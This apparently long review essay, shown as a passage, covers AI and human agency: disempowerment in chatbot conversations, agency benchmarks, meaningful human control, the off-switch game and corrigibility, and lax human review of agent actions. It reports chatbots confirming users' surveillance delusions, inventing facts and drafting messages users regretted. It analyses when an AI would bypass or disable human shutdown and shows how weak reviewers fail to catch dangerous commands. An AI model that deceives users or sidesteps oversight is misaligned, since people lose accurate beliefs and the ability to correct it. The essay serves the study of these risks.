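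They illustrate this with a resident who must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A model might convince her that the forest is degraded scrub. It might leave her understanding of the facts intact but press her to rank economic need above nature, against her own deeper values. Or she might see the forest's importance and want to protect it but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the model that misstates her position. In the last case she keeps the capacity to write a better comment, but the one she submits doesn't express what she values.

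This is narrower than most accounts of autonomy. It takes a person's circumstances as given, so even a prisoner or Raz's man in the pit can be situationally empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense. Deferring to someone else isn't disempowering by itself either.

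A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their own health. Every consultation has the potential to disempower, but most patients come to no harm because the doctor acts in their interest.

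The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used Claude models to grade them, so that people did not have to read private chats. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another gave each remaining conversation three grades, from "none" to "severe", for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information.

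That was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%. In some of the worst cases, the model told users who believed they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". Other users asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them.

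Sharma and colleagues then imagined a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

That would be 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate assumes that the rate from one week of Claude conversations holds for other models and their users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect. It also counts conversations rather than people, and a person who believes that the police are following him may have several in a day. Above all, it measures potential, not actual distortion, so a made-up fact counts even if the user dismissed it.

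Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their values. At the same imagined scale of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement. They think the true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message may never return to say so, and the researchers could not track users across conversations.

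The grading could also have made the figures too high. The model's grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, and one step separates moderate from severe. When fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, a few such errors could change the rate considerably. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their rates as precise. Still, it seems safe to conclude that severe cases are a small share of conversations but numerous in absolute terms.

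They may also be growing more common. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Personal topics also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates increased within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in the model. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, people may also have fewer technical failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample. The data can't separate these explanations.

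For all three kinds of disempowerment, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. This is worrying because developers train models partly on human approval. Sharma and colleagues tested the risk with 360 invented requests and a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The scoring model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did little to reduce them.

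### How models respond to users who lean on them

Developers have considerable influence over what a model does when a user wants it to take over. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency, which they define as the capacity to willfully shape one's future. For each behaviour, an OpenAI model wrote 3,000 imaginary user requests, and the researchers filtered these for quality and variety, keeping 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, then graded each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault it found from a list.

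| Behaviour | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 24.2% | 62–81% for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; under 10% for 12 older models |
| Doesn't steer users away from their own values | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, xAI 52.0%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | xAI highest, at 50.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1%, xAI 17.8% |
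| Helps users learn without giving the answer | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 12.7% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show that more capable models don't reliably support users' agency more. Of those tested, the more recent models asked more questions, but Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries fell from about 90% to between 12% and 24% from one generation to the next. No developer's models did well on everything. Anthropic's were the most supportive overall but also the most likely to steer users away from their own values.

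People can disagree about what counts as support. In the test of values, an imaginary user might care greatly about palindromes and have to choose between a palindrome and more money. The model loses points if it argues for the money. In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to decide, gives reasons such as stress, and promises to act on the answer. The model loses points if it complies. The first test fits the view, described in Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), that any values are compatible with autonomy if people accept them on their own. The second test is harder to reconcile with that view, because the user may have concluded on her own that she would rather not decide. Sturgeon and colleagues justify the second test by assuming that nobody should rely on today's models for consequential decisions after a single exchange.

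Ordinary people disagree about such cases too. When 468 people graded a sample of the answers, o3 matched their average grade better than individual people matched the average of the others (0.58 versus 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Using other models as judges hardly changed the rankings. Every test is a single request and answer, so the tests would not detect the gradual change in a user like Ruth, who hands over a little more each month.

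### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They felt more effective at tasks, clearer in their thinking, and better at managing emotions and dealing with people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, collected video diaries in 2025 and interviewed participants that year for about two hours in their homes and offices.

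These feelings mattered more to many of them than the chatbot's mistakes. A business owner the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to make an investor presentation. It told her several times that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%, partly by helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that such users judge a chatbot less by its reliability than by what they feel able to do with it.

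Rhonda may be right, since leaving a cult is worth far more than a presentation. But the interviews can't show whether she would have left anyway, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some perceived gains may be illusory or may not last. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants also felt more confident, even though they were giving worse answers. One interviewee, a data analyst, worried about losing mental agility when he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

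People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her to reverse prediabetes and leave her partner. People in such circumstances may benefit most from an adviser that is always available, but they may also be most at risk. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose with signs of vulnerability in a conversation.

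### When people like to defer

Perhaps people who enjoy deferring to AI are exercising their autonomy, since they chose to ask, liked the answer and came back. Reath (1998) points out in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that the usual accounts of autonomy allow people to decide, after critical reflection, to bind themselves to others. Dworkin gave the example of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gave up his freedom temporarily to do what he had decided to do. A tired parent who lets a chatbot plan the week's meals is doing something similar on a smaller scale, and having to discuss her values with it first would be a nuisance.

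But some people later reject what they approved of at the time. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, in some cases instantly. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users rated conversations with signs of such actions well below average, but rated those with only the potential for such actions above average. People's approval when they defer to an AI is therefore weak evidence that they would stand by that choice later.

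Regret is an imperfect test, though, because people also regret decisions that were entirely their own. If the café fails, Ruth may wish she had kept her $8,000 but still see lending it as her own decision. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "it went badly", because it concerns who made the decision, but someone whose message has just ended a relationship has a motive to blame the chatbot.

A lack of regret is also weak evidence that a user's deference was autonomous. Most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement kept believing them, and conversations with signs of such beliefs also received above-average ratings. But if critics take regret as proof that deference was not autonomous and dismiss contentment as a failure to notice the problem so far, then no contented user could ever prove them wrong, which was also a weakness of Lukes's theory of power.

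Christman's and Westlund's accounts suggest a test that does not depend on regret. We could tell a user that chatbots tend to agree with people and sound sure when they are wrong, then ask whether she still wants to defer to one and why. Odysseus would pass, because he knew what the Sirens did to sailors and gave his orders before he heard them. Ruth would pass if she had compared a few of the model's drafts with what she meant to say and decided to let it write to the insurance company but not to her brother. A user who had never considered that the chatbot might be flattering her would find it harder to answer.

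The test is hardest to apply to people in crisis. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' sample asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some made remarks like "my brain cannot hold structure alone". A person in that state may be unable to explain why she trusts the model, and making her explain could be cruel. On a relational account, the model might be giving her the support she needs to recover her own judgement, or it might be replacing it. One evening's transcript would look the same in either case, and the difference might appear only months later, in whether she had begun to make such decisions herself.

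## What it means for humans to be in control of an AI

Someone can have every right to check, correct and stop an AI without having much ability to do so. Ruth may know exactly what she values and still be unable to change what her agent does with her money. By her second year with the agent, she can still cancel it, but she no longer knows enough to tell which transactions she would want to reverse.

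### The right to decide and the ability to decide

Economists have studied this gap in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board of directors. The top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. Effective authority, the ability to make a decision that changes the outcome as intended, is close to real authority. A person pressing unlabelled buttons on a remote control to the universe would change outcomes but lack effective authority, because they wouldn't know what each button does.

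Real authority drifts away from the boss because she usually knows less than her subordinate. She can always overrule him, but if she can't tell his good proposals from his bad ones, and some of the alternatives are disastrous, her best policy is to approve whatever he suggests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss finds out what each project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The project she likes best is worth B to her. The one he likes best is worth αB to her, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the effort of finding out, she can expect

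E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where the first term covers the projects she picks herself and the second covers those she approves on his word. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens.

Suppose Ruth understands 80% of her financial decisions in the first year and 10% in the second, while the agent understands 90% in both years. If α is 0.9, she gets 96% of the best possible result in the first year and 83% in the second. If α is 0.5, she gets 89% and then about half. Losing effective authority therefore does her little harm if the agent's aims match hers, but a great deal if they don't. By the second year, she would also have trouble finding out whether they match.

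Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. For instance, an outside examiner who gets involved only when a thesis arrives usually has to accept it. AI agents make both problems worse, since they can propose hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Aghion and Tirole also saw a benefit in giving up control, because employees who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. This benefit doesn't obviously apply to AI, since Ruth could overrule her agent every day without making it less diligent.

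### From doing the work to holding the switch

Ruth could keep different degrees of control over her finances. She could pay each bill herself and ask the agent only what is due. She could have it prepare the payments and approve them one by one. She could tell it what she is saving for, forbid it to move more than $500 without asking, and leave the rest to it. Or she could leave everything to it and keep only the power to shut it down and replace it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe an earlier scale of this kind with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The programmers they tried it with found the roles hard to interpret, perhaps because a person can play several of them in one job.

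These arrangements are hard to rank by how much control they give Ruth. Paying every bill herself gives her control of each step, but then the agent adds little to what she can do. Approving each payment looks stricter than setting a limit, but how much control it gives her depends on how carefully she checks each one. A $500 limit enforced by her bank works even while she is asleep, whereas a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows them, and agents have sometimes failed to.

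Being able to stop an AI gives people little control if they can't replace it. A hospital that has dismissed its booking staff can switch off its scheduling agent, but then it can't book any patients. Its managers would still have the formal authority to stop the agent, but they would hardly ever dare to use it. To have effective authority, they would need to notice a fault in time and have both a working switch and someone or something else ready to take over.

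In practice, people mix these arrangements. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). About a third stepped in because of a risky command. Most also wanted the agent to check with them before it touched critical code. These programmers seem to care more about keeping the agent on the right task than about approving every step.

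### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and describes control that is more than nominal. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it soon became a central theme of discussions at the United Nations (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had defined it precisely. Having a person "in the loop" was clearly not enough, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

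*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. One condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, a weapon would have to hold its fire if children were near the target, because a commander would then have a reason not to fire. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with software that learned to reliably tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough, because tracking depends on what the system would do if the circumstances were different.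 Ruth's agent fails this condition if it would go on saving for a sailing trip after she had a child.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. This person doesn't have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver can't steer properly when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

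Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody has trained them properly. No one person then has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so on this account nobody has meaningful control.

Under the theory, people can control a weapon without approving each attack, and they can gain control of a machine by changing its surroundings instead of the machine itself. For example, a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could be under control on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. If a commander deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, the commander has meaningful control of the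 weapon.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. Ruth's agent could respond perfectly to the reasons of the company that built it and the regulators who approved it, while ignoring hers. Under the theory, it would still be under meaningful human control, even though Ruth didn't control it. The theory is therefore better suited to judging whether humanity controls AI than whether AI empowers the person using it.

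Liu and Xu's restatement requires that people understand the system, can intervene, and can trace responsibility for what it does. They add that human choices must shape the outcome. For example, a doctor who disputes an AI's diagnosis must be able to change it, and the hospital must then act on the changed diagnosis. Their version comes close to requiring effective authority. It is also stricter than the 2018 account, whose conditions could be met by a person who understood the system and took responsibility in advance but could never intervene. That difference may not matter much for a missile that flies for thirty seconds, but it matters for an agent that runs for years while its owner's wishes change.

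Liu and Xu would match the degree of human control to the risk. An AI could enter data by itself, but people would supervise it when it moderates online content and make the final decisions when it operates a surgical robot. This seems sensible, but it relies on human judgement most where mistakes are worst, so it works only if the people making those decisions actually use their judgement.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

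People can stop an AI only if it lets them. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Even without a fear of death, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't reach the goal otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

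In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague looked for conditions under which an AI would not disable its off switch. They imagined an AI that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. The AI moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without waiting for her decision, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting while she decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

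Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which it is but the AI doesn't. The AI's choices are then worth

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off: 0

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she stops the action exactly when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the AI thinks the action might be good or bad.

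Real people make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

which falls below 0 once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. With a person who errs more often than that, the AI does better to switch itself off. That wastes a useful machine but harms nobody. The danger comes when acting at once looks attractive, as it does if the AI is more confident that the action is good. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only its confidence.

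| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an errorless human | Human error rate above which the AI stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts at once |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts at once |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts at once |

An AI that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring to the person. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth 10. If she never errs, it gets 10 whether or not it defers, and if she errs with probability e, it loses an average of 10e by deferring. If it is instead certain that the action is worth −20, it can switch itself off and get 0 without risking her mistake. So the more confident an AI is, the less reason it has to let anyone stop it, whether or not its confidence is justified.

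An AI might know exactly what a person values but lack a fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. A well-designed AI would therefore keep some doubt. But designers can't add as much doubt as they like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that one with too little confidence becomes useless. Justified doubt also shrinks as an AI learns. Once it has learned everything it can from people about what they want, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to obey them. Critics of the approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. The original game avoids the problem by making the person the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, an AI might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

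Another reply is that an AI sometimes shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. However, the AI decides whom to treat as a toddler based on its own estimate of human error. In the table, an AI that is 99% sure of itself would bypass anyone it expects to be wrong 3% of the time. That includes most competent adults, and the AI could be mistaken about both numbers.

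A designer might instead try to build in deference that doesn't depend on a calculation of benefits. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to give an AI goals that would make it indifferent to shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an AI that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep the switch working.

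*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error. The results still assume an ideally rational machine making a single decision. Today's models don't make these calculations before each action, so the game doesn't predict what they will do, but it identifies an incentive that designers would have to overcome in any system that came close to ideal rationality.

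### How carefully people review what AI does

The off-switch game also assumes that the person looks before she decides. People often accept a machine's output without using their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. Shaw and Nave's participants did much the same when they adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human review. Green (2021) criticised rules that require officials to oversee government algorithms, partly because such rules let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm the algorithms cause. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve their case. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says one reason oversight fails is that reviewers have many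 cases and little time.

AI agents have created many more situations in which people must decide whether to approve an AI's actions. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from programming, where agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes what the agent will attempt, which a user can compare with what she wants, while a permission request may show only a line of code.

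An agent's request to run a command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, users had allowed everything, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

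Anthropic had a dangerous command planted among the approval requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more requests. They had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe, but wanted more independent confirmation that Anthropic's automatic check does.

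It is instructive to put such a reviewer into the off-switch game. If she allows every good action and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.864 × (−20) = −0.9

which is worse than switching off and not much better than acting without her. If she allowed everything, deferring would be worth exactly as much as acting at once. An AI has no reason to disable a switch that nobody ever presses, so it could be perfectly corrigible while people had no effective control over it.

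Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, partly because approval rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the date. However, they did not measure the code's quality directly, so they could not rule out improvement.

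Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that programmers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Of the programmers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make programmers check more closely. Among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not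 representative, and people may misreport their own habits.

Approval rates could also be a poor measure of control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that experienced users have moved from approving steps to watching the work.

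This is plausible, and most good managers treat experienced staff this way. But the figures don't show that users intervene when it matters. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person might reliably interrupt for both reasons and still miss the command that deletes a database. The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially in complex tasks. These questions keep people involved, but they depend on the AI recognising when it needs human input.

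*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to detect and slow the decline. A company could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. It could also bar people from reviewing work they stand to benefit from, and have staff regularly do the task without AI so they remember how.

### Whether people can control what they cannot follow

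People may be unable to understand an AI's work however hard they try, so more careful review would not solve the whole problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

Companies have long faced a similar problem. The directors of a firm that builds bridges may be unable to check any of its engineers' calculations. But they decide which bridges to build, how much to spend and what loads the bridges must carry. They also hire outside engineers to inspect the designs, and can dismiss the chief engineer. Most people would say that the board controls the firm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could agree, since tracing requires somebody to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, but not every step of its work. Liu and Xu want people to understand how an AI reaches its decisions, but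 they discuss a weaker standard that requires only an explanation of the decision at hand. A director could ask an engineer for such an explanation, but might not be able to tell whether it was true.

But a board's control over its engineers depends on more than the directors. Equally able engineers outside the firm would be glad to find a mistake. The firm's own engineers have reputations to lose and can go to prison. A design takes months, which leaves time to ask questions. If an AI were more capable than any person, the only equally able inspector might be another AI, which could share its blind spots if the two had similar training. The AI being inspected would have no career to lose, and it might make thousands of decisions between board meetings.

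Without outside inspectors, the board could still dismiss the chief engineer, but it wouldn't know whether the next one was better. It could change the outcome, but not as it intended. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, E would be close to zero, so the board would get about e × α × B. If the engineers were competent and shared the board's aims, that might be nearly everything it wanted. The board would then be well served but not in control. Altman and Brockman fear this even from a perfectly aligned AI.

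Optimists can answer that E needn't be high for every detail. People could save their attention for choosing plans, which they already push back on much more than single commands, and have rival AI systems criticise each plan. But whoever draws up the plans has a good deal of power over the choice, like the head of sales in Dahl's company who proposed every policy that the president approved. Rival systems help only if they disagree when they should and people can judge their arguments.

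People can probably keep control where checking a result is much easier than producing it, or where they can enforce a limit without understanding what the AI does within it. The directors can test a bridge with loaded lorries before anyone else drives across. Ruth can confirm that the tax office has accepted her return, and her bank can limit the agent to $500. But she would have to understand pensions about as well as the agent does to know whether another pension would have served her better in thirty years.

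## Measuring empowerment, and building AI to increase it

A programmer can write a $500 limit into an AI agent, but the agent can't follow an instruction to empower someone until somebody defines empowerment as a quantity. Researchers have proposed several such quantities, and some have built assistants that try to increase them. Because people's wants change and are hard to infer, most of the proposals ignore what a person wants today and measure what she could bring about if she wanted to.

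### The capacity of a channel

The best-known measure of empowerment comes from research on animals and robots. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for something that would be useful to an organism whatever it later needed. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, so the researchers tried to measure options in general. They called this quantity "empowerment". Their term refers to how much power someone has, so an assistant empowers someone in the ordinary sense when it increases that quantity.

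They treat the world as a communication channel, rather like a telephone line. A person's actions go in at one end, and later states of the world come out at the other. The more an outcome reveals about which action led to it, the more difference the action made. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action, and S is the later state as far as the person can perceive it. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before A is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions, so E depends on what a person could do, whatever she actually does.

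Suppose Ruth has $1,000 and can tell her agent to put it into her pension, her mortgage, a savings account or the sailing trip. If the agent always obeys, her four instructions have four different results, and she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If it gets one instruction in ten wrong and sends the money to one of the other three destinations at random, she has 1.37 bits. If the agent has decided that the pension is best and puts the money there whatever she says, only one result is possible and she has 0 bits, even if she would have chosen the pension herself.

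The measure's main attraction is that an assistant can't score well by producing good outcomes on Ruth's behalf, which fits the view that control is part of empowerment. But it only counts how many different results her actions can reliably produce. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay into the mortgage when she says pension, into the savings account when she says mortgage, and so on through the four options. Each instruction still has its own certain result, so she still has 2 bits, although she never gets what she asks for. Until she works out the pattern, she is little better off than the person with a million unlabelled buttons.

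### Training assistants to empower people

In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. Empowerment is very hard to compute exactly, so they simulated a person acting at random and rewarded the assistant when that person could end up in more varied places. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate effective empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions influence what happens later, rather than the most influence the person could have. Neither method requires guessing the person's goal, but both groups worked in simple worlds that resembled video games.

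*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write programs. These models often suggest a large block of code that begins well and then does something the programmer didn't want. When the next line is easy to predict, typing it has little influence on the future, so the programmer has little empowerment at that moment. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

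To train the assistant, the researchers cut finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate how probable the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above 2^−η, where the researchers chose η. In their study with people, η was 4, so the threshold was about 6%. That allows about fifty words if each has a 95% probability, but only three if each has a 50% probability.

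Eighteen programmers spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited in length. 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

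These results are about what people liked and kept, not whether they could do more. When a language model played the programmer, its success rate was on average 192% higher than with a more conventionally trained assistant. But all the tasks were competition problems, where it is unusually clear what a program should do.

Predictable steps can also be important. Almost everyone clicks "accept" on a loan agreement, so a banking assistant that automates predictable steps might click it for them. It would leave people the choices that vary most from person to person, which might be as minor as the colours on the screen.

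An assistant that maximises channel capacity directly can do much worse. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) imagine an assistant that can either let a person reach any of four goals or give her seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She has three steps. With the switches, she can flip one of the seven or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of capacity. With the goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or reach none, so there are 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The assistant that maximises capacity gives her the switches, and she can't reach any of her goals.

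Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also considered rewarding an assistant when events reveal which goal a person was pursuing. Suppose there are two possible goals, and a device delivers the one she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. A second device delivers the wrong goal 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. Events reveal 0.9 bits about her goal with either device, but with the second she never attains it. The researchers proved that if a person has a good enough chance of attaining her goals, events must reveal something about which one she was pursuing, and that the amount revealed can never exceed capacity. But neither high capacity nor events that reveal her goal guarantee that she can attain anything.

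### Counting the goals a person could attain

A measure of power can take goals into account even if nobody knows which goal a person has. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average, over a wide range of possible goals, if it pursued each one perfectly. Suppose a machine can go left to one outcome, or right to a choice between two others. If each outcome is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the machine can expect 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right, because there it can take the better of two. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to seek power across a wide range of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this result as one reason to measure power.

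Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI to increase people's power instead of its own. People don't pursue goals perfectly, so the AI has to have a model of how they behave, mistakes included. From this it calculates C, the chance that a person would attain a certain goal if she pursued it, with a small deduction for delay. Her individual power is

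I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all her possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that makes reliable goals count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Four goals at even odds give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Ruth's agent shows how this differs from channel capacity.

| What the agent does with Ruth's $1,000 | Channel capacity | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
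| Always obeys her | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Obeys 90% of the time, otherwise picks another destination at random | 1.37 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Obeys half the time, otherwise does nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits |
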